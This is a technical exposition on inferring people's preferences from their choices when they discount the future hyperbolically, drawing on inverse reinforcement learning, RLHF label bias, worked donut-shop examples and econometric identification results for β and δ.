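An observer who never sees the options change may not notice that they have inferred the wrong preferences. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with mistaken models, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, though, the model would wrongly predict that she would carry on with the task. A model that included her real goal but got some details wrong might still predict her actions over the original 100 days less accurately.

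### How one observer can make both mistakes

Steinhardt and Evans also describe an observer who makes both mistakes about the same person. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The observer tries to infer how much she values finishing, assuming that she plans optimally except for an unknown amount of softmax noise.

After six days of waiting, the observer is very confident that finishing is worth less to Alice than the effort it takes. If she cared about the task, a noisy optimal planner would wait with probability below one half each day, since waiting carries a small penalty and risks missing the deadline. The probability of eight waits in a row would then be below 1 in 256. If she doesn't care, her waiting is consistent with the model.

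Then Alice does the work. The observer can no longer conclude that she doesn't care about the task, so it infers that her choices are very noisy. After nine days of observation, its average estimate of how much she values the task is back to about where it was before the first day.

A similar simulation in the textbook compares the probability each model assigns to the agent doing the work at the last minute. With two days left, the model that assumes optimal planning assigns this a probability of 0.005, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting assigns about 0.2. The second figure is still low because that model also allows for agents who don't care about the task and agents who discount so steeply that they would not work even at the deadline.

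As the agent repeats the donut walk, the observer increasingly attributes it to taste rather than noise. Each walk to D2 has a probability below one half if the donuts are identical, but can be almost certain if D2's are better. Even an observer who starts with odds of a million to one against a difference in the donuts will come to believe in it after about 20 walks, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The walks are sound evidence against pure noise, but the observer treats all of that evidence as support for a difference in taste because they have not considered present bias.

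### Why random-error models do not repair the inference

Allowing for random errors does make inference more robust. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a model of strictly optimal behaviour tolerates no error in its assumptions about the planner, whereas the softmax model tolerates many kinds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the softmax model is robust to any mistake about α, which sets the amount of noise. Softmax choices depend only on the product of α and the values, so an observer who assumes half the true α will infer utilities twice as large but still rank the options correctly.

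Softmax errors are independent of each other, given the agent's situation. They are rarer when they would lose the agent more utility, and over many choices the agent still picks the better of two options more often than the worse one. The errors that present bias causes in a naive agent have none of these properties.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with assuming that a person's errors are independent. Suppose someone can walk to work by several routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. If the observer already knows the person's utilities, the softmax model still confidently predicts route B on day five. It treats the four errors as unrelated, so they don't change its prediction.

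Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the softmax rule to whole policies rather than individual walks. In their model, a person draws one policy, with better policies more likely, and keeps to it. If someone has taken route A for four days, the model predicts route A again. Laidlaw and Dragan tested it on people playing *Overcooked*, a cooking game for two players, and found that it predicted the players' actions far better than the usual softmax model.

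This accounts for the repetition of the error but not its direction. Before seeing any walks, the model would still assign a lower probability to a policy of going to D2 than to one of going to D1, because D1 is better whatever the donut is worth. It can learn that the agent has a habit of going to D2, but it does not attribute the habit to an excessive weight on immediate rewards. The experiment also took the players' utilities as known, so it tested predictions of behaviour, not inferences about what people want.

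Softmax and naive agents also differ in how their errors change with the stakes. At D2's door, a softmax agent that does not discount, with α = 0.1, mistakenly chooses the donut over the cafe about 20 per cent of the time. If all utilities are ten times larger, the probability falls to less than one in a million. The naive agent makes the same mistake at either scale, because the donut's discounted utility is still higher than the cafe's (100 against 80, instead of 10 against 8). Its loss, measured without discounting, rises from 14 to 140. The textbook compares a softmax agent to a person who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but takes more care when the stakes are high. A present-biased person may fail to do so even when the stakes are very high.

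Mistakes can also be small individually and large in total, as when a naive person keeps putting off a task. A softmax model can easily account for one delay that does little harm by treating it as a random error. A long series of delays is much harder to account for this way, because each one has to be another independent error in the same direction.

More data helps when an agent's errors are random, but can make the observer's inference worse when they are systematic. Suppose an observer ignores discounting, assumes α = 0.1 and considers only two hypotheses. The true one is that the donut is worth 10 and the cafe 24, and the false one swaps these values. A walk that ends at D2 is about four times as likely under the false hypothesis. If the observer starts with even odds, five such walks make the odds about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis. An agent with the true utilities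 and purely random errors would usually have ended up at the cafe, and the same calculation would have led to the right answer.

The same problem affects systems that learn from people's stated preferences. To train a language model with human feedback, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward function to their choices with the softmax rule. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that this usually treats people's errors as uniform noise. They study biases such as anchoring and the conjunction fallacy, but the arithmetic is the same for present bias. In their main simulations, three out of four labels favour the biased answer over the correct one. A softmax model that fits these labels must give the biased answer a reward higher by (ln 3)/α, or about 1.1/α. More labels in the same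 proportion make the estimate more precise but do not move it towards the truth.

Horter and colleagues give less weight to comparisons that another language model rates as likely to be biased. This can reduce the damage, but it requires information about which choices are biased, which the comparisons alone do not provide.

A wrong assumption about how an agent plans can matter more than the agent's bias itself. In simulations described in *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer that knew each agent's biases learned better from some irrational agents than from others, but these differences were much smaller than the loss from treating every agent as softmax-optimal.

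Noise and bias can be hard to tell apart. *Noise and Bias*, a seminar paper on economic decisions, notes recent work suggesting that some well-known anomalies may come from regularities in the noise itself. It proposes that people mix imprecise maximisation with simple shortcuts. An observer should therefore not treat every repeated deviation as proof of a separate bias. But if the noise has a regular direction, a model with independent softmax errors is still wrong.

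### In what sense the walk is irrational

Every step of the naive agent's walk is optimal given how the agent values its options at that moment and what it believes it will do next. The highest value available is 4.0 at the start and 10 at D2's door. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a strategy with this property "perception-perfect", and they apply the same standard to sophisticated agents. An observer who examined each decision separately, using the right discount function, would find no mistake.

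The walk is irrational as a whole because the agent could have done better by its own standards. At the start, it assigned a value of 3.33 to a donut at D1 and 2.5 to one at D2, and it never came to prefer getting the same donut later. It ended up at D2 because it wrongly expected to reach the cafe.

Correcting this false belief does not make the agent an optimal planner. Once it predicts its own behaviour correctly, it becomes the sophisticated agent and takes the detour, although it would rather reach the cafe by the direct road. At the start it wants to walk past D2, but it knows that it will want to go in when it reaches the door, and it cannot commit in advance to walking past.

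Despite this disagreement, the agent's utilities stay at 10 for a donut and 24 for the cafe meal throughout the walk. Only the weights on them change with distance. The observer mistakes this change in weights for an error or a difference in taste.

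## Inferring utilities and biases together

An observer can avoid these mistakes by inferring present bias together with the utilities. Evans and colleagues do this by applying Bayes' rule to a list of candidate agents. The list includes naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, so the observer no longer has to explain every walk to D2 as noise or taste.

### The agent as a program

Each agent on the list has beliefs as well as utilities, a planner type, k and α. Its beliefs are a probability distribution over possible states of the world, such as which restaurants are open. The agent updates them by Bayes' rule when it observes something, and averages the value of each action over the states it considers possible.

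Evans and colleagues write the agent as a short program in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. The program consists of two functions that call each other. One gives the probability of each action in a given state at a given delay. The other computes an action's expected utility. To do this, it calls the first function to predict the next action and then calls itself to value that action. The calls stop at a final state.

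The naive and sophisticated programs differ only in the delay they use for that prediction. To study a different bias, a researcher can rewrite the agent program without changing the inference procedure.

Utilities, beliefs, k and α can take any value within a range, so Evans and colleagues replace each range with a grid of values. They run the program for every combination, with independent uniform priors. The calculation is exact for the agents on the grid, but the number of agents grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten values for each of six unknowns make a million agents, and the observer has to solve a planning problem for each one.

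### Working backwards from the donut walk

The walk past the two donut shops is simple enough to work backwards by hand from the agent's choices to its utilities. D1 is 2 steps from the start. The direct road passes D2 after 3 steps and reaches the cafe after 5. Suppose the observer knows that a donut is worth 10 and that the agent is naive, has k = 1 and makes no random errors, so the only unknown is the cafe's utility, V.

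The agent's two choices imply that the cafe's utility, V, is between 20 and 30. At the start, it took the direct road instead of going to D1. D1 offers the same donut sooner than D2, so the agent must have taken that road because it preferred the cafe to D1. That requires V/6 > 10/3, so V is above 20. At D2's door, it preferred a donut now to the cafe two steps later. That requires 10 > V/3, so V is below 30.

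For other values of k, the same two comparisons give

10(1 + 5k)/(1 + 2k) < V < 10(1 + 2k).

| k | Lowest cafe utility | Highest cafe utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 22 | 50 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 90 |

When k is 0.25 or less, no cafe utility fits, because the discount curve is too shallow for the agent to change its mind on the way. When k is larger, V is always above 15. An observer who is sure the agent is naive can therefore conclude that it gets more utility from the cafe than from a donut, even without knowing k. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the upper limit on V rises with k without bound.

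The sophisticated agent's 6-step detour gives a similar result. The cafe must be good enough for the agent to prefer the detour to D1, but not so good that the agent would expect to walk past D2. With k = 1, V must be between 23.3 and 30. No cafe utility fits the detour unless k is above 0.5.

Softmax noise turns these sharp limits into probabilities. The next table shows the probability that a naive agent with α = 10 takes the direct road and then stops at D2, for twelve combinations of V and k.

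| Cafe utility | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 19 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the observer initially considers all twelve agents equally likely, Bayes' rule gives each agent a probability equal to its entry divided by the total, about 4.1. Summing each row gives a probability of 29 per cent that the cafe is worth 19, 47 per cent that it is worth 25 and 24 per cent that it is worth 40. The probability that it is worth only 5, less than a donut, is below 0.1 per cent.

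This confidence depends on ruling out careless agents. A careless agent that prefers donuts, with α = 0.1, k = 1 and a cafe utility of 5, takes this walk about 23 per cent of the time. One walk favours the best-fitting naive agent over the careless one by a factor of only 4.4, but three such walks favour it by a factor of about 85. Repeated walks now help the observer because the agents being considered include one that explains the repetition.

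### What the model concludes

Evans and colleagues give each restaurant an immediate utility and a delayed utility that arrives one step later, so their model can represent foods that are especially tempting at close range. For example, a donut might have an immediate utility of 10 and a delayed utility of −6, for a total of 4. With k = 1, it is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 to an agent at the door, but only 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 to an agent three steps away.

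Under the model, the walk to D2 implies that the agent is either naive or very noisy in its choices, assuming that it knows the map and that the donuts are identical. If it is naive, the cafe's utility must be higher than the donut's, but not by too much.

Given the detour, the probability is concentrated along a ridge where the cafe's utility and k rise together. If the cafe's utility is low, no value of k explains the detour well, because the agent would have gone straight to a donut shop. If the utility is very high relative to k, the agent could have taken the direct road without giving in. Reporting only the most probable value of each quantity would hide that the estimates depend on each other.

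In the model, a false belief can also explain the detour. Suppose a noodle shop on the longer route is closed. An agent that likes noodles and thinks the shop is open would walk there, find it closed and continue to the cafe. If the agent strongly believed the shop was open, the detour is most plausible when it also likes noodles a lot. If it did not believe this, how much it likes noodles makes no difference. An observer who assumed that the agent knew about the closure would miss this explanation.

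Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study false beliefs in a different setting, where a person compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour. In their example, the person wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the map reappears on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An observer who assumes that the person's beliefs are correct concludes that something on the left must be desirable.

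Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by scoring each clip as the reward collected during it plus the reward the person expects afterward. The observer infers the two parts separately, so a mistaken expectation need not distort the inferred reward. They prove that this method recovers the person's preferences if a reward function can represent them and the person's comparisons all reflect the same beliefs, right or wrong, about what will follow. The method does not handle time inconsistency, because it assumes a person who compares long-run outcomes with almost no discounting.

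In their last example, Evans and colleagues fit the model to three walks by the same agent, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 to the agent preferring the cafe. The donut visits count for less because temptation can explain them, and the walk to the cafe is a detour of the kind a sophisticated agent would take. The probability rises further if the prior gives less weight to very noisy agents. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts.

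A probability of 0.59 is still close to even. If the observer initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the three walks change the odds from 1:1 to about 1.4:1.

### How people explain the same walks

To check whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them. In the first experiment, 120 subjects, who knew that the agent was familiar with the area, saw it go to the cafe twice. One group then saw it walk to D2, and the other saw it take the detour. Subjects rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Both groups gave the highest ratings to the explanation about temptation (giving in to it or avoiding it), above others such as a wish for variety or for a long walk.

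This design favoured temptation as an explanation, since the earlier walks suggested a preference for the cafe and the instructions ruled out ignorance. The second experiment removed both pieces of information. Thirty-one subjects explained the walk to D2 in their own words and 40 explained the detour, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences were now more common than those based on time inconsistency. For example, some subjects suggested that the agent did not know about the nearer donut shop.

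The model also ranked time inconsistency lower, because it explains the walks only for a narrow range of utilities. In the hand calculation with k = 1, a naive agent that knows about D1 stops at D2 only if the cafe is worth between 20 and 30, while a naive agent that thinks D1 is closed stops there whenever the cafe is worth less than 30. If all cafe utilities from 0 to 100 are equally likely beforehand, the walk is three times as probable for the agent with the false belief as for the agent that knows about D1.

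In both conditions, the model's top three explanations out of four matched the subjects'. This is a lenient test, because two random rankings of four explanations would have the same top three a quarter of the time.

In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three walks and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. Fifty-four per cent said the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent margin of 7 percentage points, but for 50 subjects that is only one standard error. The correct margin is about 14 points, which gives a range of 40 to 68 per cent, so the result is compatible with guessing. But it counts against the idea that people just infer a preference for whatever the agent chose most often, because then almost nobody would have said the cafe.

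The match between 54 and 59 per cent is also weaker than it looks, because the first number is a share of people and the second is a degree of belief. If every subject had believed with 59 per cent confidence that the agent preferred the cafe, all 50 would have chosen it.

### What the experiments leave untested

No real person took these walks, so there were no true preferences to compare with the model's conclusions. The subjects' judgements served as the standard instead, but people may misread each other. Someone who thinks of donuts as a temptation may see weakness of will in a person who just likes donuts. Evans and colleagues name a better standard and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

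The conclusions also depend on which agents the observer includes. In the twelve-agent example, k = 2 is the most probable discount parameter, at 48 per cent, partly because it fits two of the four cafe utilities. If the observer leaves out the agents with a cafe utility of 40, k = 1 becomes the most probable, at 37 per cent, though the walk is the same. Uniform priors do not avoid this problem, because the observer still has to decide where each range ends. Observing more walks would reduce the effect of the priors on some questions, but cannot distinguish agents that would behave identically on every walk.

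The method also assumes that a person's policy stays fixed over time, an assumption that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) attributes to it and several others. But someone who gives in at D2 on Monday might learn from it and take the detour on Tuesday. A model with one fixed type would have to explain one of those walks some other way, for instance as noise.

### Other planners and other unknowns

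Hyperbolic discounting is one way to model someone who plans to eat well and then has a donut. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) instead models a person as two systems with different utilities and discount factors. The deliberate system 2 makes the choice, but incurs a self-control cost equal to ψ times the utility that the impulsive system 1 gives up.

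Suppose that a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. If the snack is immediate, kale is worth 1 − ψ to the person and the donut −1, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is t steps away, the limit rises to 2(γ₂/γ₁)^t, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of systems 1 and 2. With γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5, the person chooses kale two or more steps ahead but a donut at shorter notice, even though each system discounts exponentially.

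The paper simulates people with these parameters on a grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie, then tries to recover their utilities. People who start near the donut eat it, so the utilities inferred under a model with a single rational planner imply that they like donuts. An assistant relying on this result would offer a donut to someone whose deliberate side would rather have nothing. The utilities inferred under the correct two-system model imply that only system 1 likes donuts.

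The simulation gave every model the true discount factors and plenty of data, so it tested only part of the joint problem. Even then, search methods that improved the fit step by step got stuck on poor answers, and the researcher had to use a slower global search. Treating system 2's utilities as the person's real ones is a judgement about welfare that cannot be made from behaviour alone.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, start from known utilities and infer the discount function. Their data are the times at which an agent switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally good at those times, so the method searches for the discount parameters that make their values as close as possible. In one simulated task, an agent first spends its income and later starts to invest it. In this task and one other, the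 method gave roughly the right parameters, even after the researchers added noise to the switching times.

These agents are time-consistent in the sense used here, although Schultheis and colleagues describe them as reversing their preferences. They discount because the task might end at any time, at a rate they don't know. The longer it lasts, the lower they estimate that rate to be, and the more patient they become. But their weights on future dates stay in the original proportions, which is the condition for consistency. At D2's door, an agent with weights of 1/(1 + t), counted from the start of the donut walk, would compare 10 with 24 × (1/6)/(1/4) = 16 and walk on to the cafe. The method therefore suits resolute planners, but not naive or sophisticated ones.

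In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study several people who share a reward function but have different discount factors, and infer both the function and the factors. They note that more reward functions fit when the discount factors are unknown. The people in their model discount exponentially, so each is consistent over time.

Researchers have applied the same approach to other biases. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer which objects a driver tends to overlook. They test the method on simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded on real roads.

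### Inference from real behaviour

Most large-scale work on real choices still assumes that people plan consistently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning and find that both fields usually assume people maximise exponentially discounted reward. Both fields also use the same softmax formula, though economists usually attribute the randomness in choices to circumstances known to the person but not the observer. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn people's route preferences.

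Studies that also estimate how people discount or plan are much smaller. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, recorded students' progress on a long task and found that those who discounted future rewards more steeply procrastinated more. *Now or later* fits a planning model to the students' work over a semester and concludes that discounting, the effort of working and the chance of success all help explain the delays. The inferred discount factors correlate with the students' choices between sooner and later sums of money, which is an independent check that the donut experiments lacked.

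However, an exponential discounter with a low γ may also start late, so steep discounting is not the same as time inconsistency. Chebolu and Dayan (2024) make the same point in the title of a related paper, *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer both people's utilities and how far ahead they look. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model contains several planners with the same reward function. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another component learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

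Short foresight is closely related to present bias. If a planner counts the next n steps fully and ignores the rest, Skalse and Abate treat it as having a non-exponential discount function. Kim and colleagues, however, fix γ at 0.99 instead of estimating a discount rate.

Their model ranked the person's actual next action as most likely 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the highway task. A standard method with unlimited foresight did so 54.9 and 62.9 per cent of the time. A model that copied people's actions without inferring utilities predicted them better than either. The inferred reward functions changed much less. Those from the first two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Better assumptions about planning clearly improved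 the predictions, but there is little sign that they changed the conclusions about what people wanted.

The most direct estimate of present bias comes from household finances. *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* (Laibson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies American households whose head finished high school but has no college degree. Among those with a credit card, between 50 and 64 per cent carry expensive card debt from month to month, depending on age. This borrowing suggests impatience, but households in their fifties with such debt also have average wealth of more than four times the average income for their age, which suggests they are patient when they save.

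Laibson and colleagues simulate households with different values of β, δ and risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and look for the combination that best reproduces 16 statistics on debt and wealth. Assuming that households are naive, they estimate β = 0.53, δ = 0.99 and risk aversion of 1.9. If they require β to be 1, they estimate δ = 0.96 and risk aversion of 1.5. Leaving out the bias therefore changes the inferred utility function as well as the discount rate.

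With an assumed real interest rate of 11 per cent on card debt, the estimate of β has a standard error of 0.11, which seems to rule out exponential discounting. If the rate is closer to 6 per cent, the estimate moves close to 1, because borrowing is then cheap enough for a patient household to do it while saving. The same debts and savings can therefore be evidence of strong present bias or of almost none, depending on the interest rate the observer assumes.

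## What choices can and cannot identify

Data on more households would have made Laibson and colleagues' estimate of β more precise, but the estimate would still have depended on the interest rate they assumed. Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Without identification, a larger sample describes behaviour more exactly, but several explanations still fit that behaviour equally well.

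Suppose a task costs an agent c now and brings a known benefit of 10 in the next period, while skipping it has a utility of 0. The agent makes softmax choices with α = 1 and does the task half the time. Doing the task and skipping it must then be equally valuable, so

−c + βδ · 10 = 0, or c = 10βδ.

The task costs 5 if βδ is 0.5 and 9 if βδ is 0.9. With 100 observations, the observer knows how often the agent does the task to within about 10 percentage points, and with a million, to within about 0.1 percentage points. The added precision doesn't help the observer choose between the two explanations, because both imply a frequency of exactly one half.

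The explanations do lead to different predictions. If the benefit rose to 12, the first agent would do the task 73 per cent of the time and the second 86 per cent.

### Every β and δ can fit the same choices

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove that the same problem arises in general. Their agent is a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounter who chooses from a fixed set of actions in each of T periods. The observer knows how each action changes the agent's state, and exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state and period. One action, the reference action, is assumed to have a utility of 0 in every state and period. Economists make this normalisation because choices reveal only differences in utility. Under these conditions, for any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities for the other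 actions reproduces all the choice probabilities.

The proof works backwards from the last period, when there is no future to consider. The logarithm of the odds of choosing an action over the reference action is then simply the action's utility. Once the observer has these utilities, they can calculate how much it is worth to the agent to reach each state in the last period. One period earlier,

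log odds of an action = its utility + βδ × (value of where it leads − value of where the reference action leads).

Once the observer has picked β and δ, they can calculate the action's utility by subtraction, using the log odds from the data and the values from the previous step.

Before going back another period, the observer calculates how an earlier self would value each state. That self applies β to both of the later periods, so only δ affects how it weighs one against the other. It also correctly expects the present-biased choices that appear in the data. The observer then subtracts again and repeats these steps back to the first period. The steps work for any β and δ, so choice data of this kind can never rule out a pair of values.

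To see this in the example, suppose the agent has to sign up for the task one period in advance, and signs up half the time. When signing up, it values reaching the task at 0.69 + 5δ(1 − β). The 0.69 (ln 2) is the value of being able to pick whichever option looks better on the day. The other term arises because the earlier self cares more about the benefit than the later self does, and the agent obtains that benefit half the time. The agent is indifferent about signing up when the cost of doing so equals βδ times this total.

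| β | δ | Cost of the task | Cost of signing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 1.07 |

All four agents sign up half the time and then do the task half the time. The first is impatient but consistent. The second has a serious self-control problem. When it looks ahead, it values the benefit at twice the cost, but it still skips the task half the time.

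Choices alone do not identify even an exponential discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018) point out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95 or restrict the form of the utility function. The softmax rule is another strong assumption. Abbring and Daljord cite Norets and Tang's result that the discount factor could be anything from 0 to 1 if the observer assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the random part of utility.

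### Changes to the future that leave the present alone

The observer in the first example could learn βδ by raising the benefit from 10 to 12. The log odds of doing the task would rise from 0 to 2βδ. If the agent then did the task 73 per cent of the time, the log odds would be 1 and βδ would be 0.5. This works only if the cost of the task stays the same. Economists call the assumption that an action has the same utility today in two situations that lead to different futures an exclusion restriction.

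Abbring and Daljord give the example of a Medicare drug insurance scheme in which patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their drugs once their spending for the year passed $275, and the full cost once it passed $2,510. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looked ahead would cut back earlier if she expected to reach that level before the year ended. The exclusion restriction is that a prescription benefits the patient equally whether she has spent, say, $1,500 or $2,400 so far. It would fail if patients who had spent more were also sicker.

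In another example, drivers collect points towards a reward when they buy petrol, and they buy more often as they get closer to the reward. If a tank of petrol is equally useful to them however many points they have, this pattern is evidence about how they discount the future.

A single restriction may not be enough to identify the discount factor, even for an exponential discounter. Suppose some event adds 1 to the agent's utility in the next period and takes 1 away in the period after. With a discount factor of γ, the log odds of an action that leads to this event change by γ − γ². The change is 0.21 whether γ is 0.3 or 0.7, because a more patient agent cares more about both the gain and the loss that follows it. Abbring and Daljord construct a complete model in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the choices.

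A present-biased agent has two unknown discounting parameters, β and δ, so the observer needs at least two restrictions to identify them. The observer also needs at least three periods, because in the next-to-last period only one future period remains, and restrictions from that period give information only about the product βδ.

In the simplest case, the observer can vary one benefit that arrives after one period and another that arrives after two, with no choices in between. Each extra unit of the first raises the log odds by βδ, and each extra unit of the second by βδ². If these increases are 0.4 and 0.2, then δ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and β = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

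When the agent makes further choices in between, each restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ whose coefficients come from the data. Abbring and colleagues prove that two restrictions, in periods a and b, leave at most (T − a)(T − b) pairs of β and δ. With ten periods and restrictions in periods 2 and 5, the limit is 40. Each remaining pair has its own utility function. If the two equations share a common factor, as they do when both restrictions apply in the next-to-last period, the limit does not hold and infinitely many pairs may fit. When there is no final period, the limit is the square of the number of states.

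The second restriction also tests exponential discounting. The observer sets β = 1, uses the first restriction to find δ and then works out the utilities. If these do not satisfy the second restriction, no consistent agent with that δ made the choices. Sometimes no pair of β and δ satisfies both restrictions, so at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong.

### Why the product is easier to estimate than its parts

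Identification assumes unlimited data, and β and δ are hard to tell apart with a realistic amount. In a three-period model, the agent's first-period response to a change in the future is the sum of three terms, proportional to βδ, (βδ)² and βδ². Only the last term depends on how the product βδ divides into β and δ, and it is often small.

An agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 and another with these values swapped both have βδ = 0.4. If an action leads to an extra utility of 1 in the next period and 0.1 in the period after, the log odds of taking it rise by 0.42 for the first agent and 0.432 for the second, so the rates at which they take it differ by about 0.3 percentage points. About 13,000 observations with the extra utility and 13,000 without it would be enough to estimate the rise in log odds to within 0.05. To tell the two agents apart with similar confidence, the observer would need more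 than 200,000 of each, even if they already knew βδ exactly.

Abbring and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with a million agents, six states, three periods, β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. With the true choice probabilities, their method recovered both parameters exactly. But when they used 100 simulated data sets, the estimates were spread along the curve β = 0.40/δ, so they could estimate the product βδ fairly precisely but not β and δ separately. An exponential model fitted to data from the same agents gave a discount factor of 0.40. Someone relying on this model would conclude that the agents were time-consistent but extremely impatient.

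A similar ambiguity may affect real estimates. Abbring and colleagues note that an exponential model fitted to American households' margarine purchases gives a weekly discount factor of 0.41. Taken literally, this factor means that a shopper gives utility four weeks away about 3 per cent of the weight of utility today. A shopper with β close to 0.41 and δ close to 1 would respond to next week's prices in much the same way. The exclusion restriction here is that rival brands' prices help predict what the shopper will pay later but do not affect the utility of buying a given brand today.

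Stronger assumptions about utility can identify a single pair of β and δ in theory, but the estimates may still be imprecise. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) assumes that a sophisticated agent's utilities stay the same over time and that enough pairs of actions and states have equal utility. With J states and at least 3J − 1 periods of data, β and δ then have unique values if the choices vary enough over time.

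In Tsubota's simulation of 10,000 people over 16 periods, the true values were β = 0.85 and δ = 0.9. The standard errors were 0.20 for β and 0.15 for δ, but only 0.012 and 0.004 for the two utility parameters. The utility parameters are easier to estimate because choices in the last period reveal them directly, and they are assumed to be the same in earlier periods. The uncertainty about β is large enough to include both strong present bias and no present bias.

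### A proof that failed

For several years, economists cited a more optimistic result. In a 2015 paper on women's decisions to have mammograms, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang modelled partially naive agents. They claimed that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model could generate would identify β, δ, the utilities and the agents' belief β̂ about their later selves.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that Fang and Wang's proof fails. The proof sets up a system with more equations than unknowns and uses a theorem about such systems that applies to almost all conceivable data. But for almost all conceivable data, no parameter values make the model fit. The data that the model can generate are among the rare exceptions, to which the theorem does not apply.

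Abbring and Daljord illustrate the error of treating a count of equations as proof of identification. In their example, three measurements should each equal a₁ + a₂, which gives three equations in two unknowns. If the model is correct, the measurements are all equal, so infinitely many pairs of a₁ and a₂ fit and the observer learns only their sum. If the measurements differ, no pair fits.

Although Fang and Wang's proof of identification failed, Abbring and colleagues think the parameters may well be identified. They cite an identification proof for partially naive agents in a three-period model with a particular set of restrictions. Their own method requires a sophisticated agent because it uses the observed choice probabilities as the agent's predictions of its own behavior, whereas a partially naive agent's predictions are wrong and do not appear in the data.

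### What stays hidden when the discounting is known

Suppose the observer knows the discount function and the type of planner, and only the utilities are unknown. Many reward functions still fit. For an exponential discounter, one can construct them by potential shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for the final one, and add

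γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. At the time of entering, that loss is worth γΦ(s′), so the two cancel, like a loan at the agent's own discount rate. The only change left is −Φ(s) for the state the agent is in now. It lowers the value of every action there equally, so softmax choices stay the same.

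Conversely, two reward functions that produce the same softmax behaviour in a given environment can differ only by shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains this result and traces it to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards in situations that never arise can also take any value.

Skalse and Abate extend this to other discount functions. They say that two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state s, replacing one with the other changes the naive agent's values for all actions by the same amount Φ(s). They define sophisticated potential shaping in the same way, using the sophisticated agent's values. In environments that must end within a fixed number of steps, a naive agent's softmax behaviour determines the reward function only up to naive potential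 shaping, and a sophisticated agent's only up to sophisticated potential shaping.

For any Φ, Skalse and Abate construct a second reward function by working backwards from the last states, adjusting each reward to offset the changes that come after it. With exponential discounting, the formula for this adjustment uses only Φ and γ. Other discount functions have no such simple formula, because the adjustment can depend on everything that may happen later.

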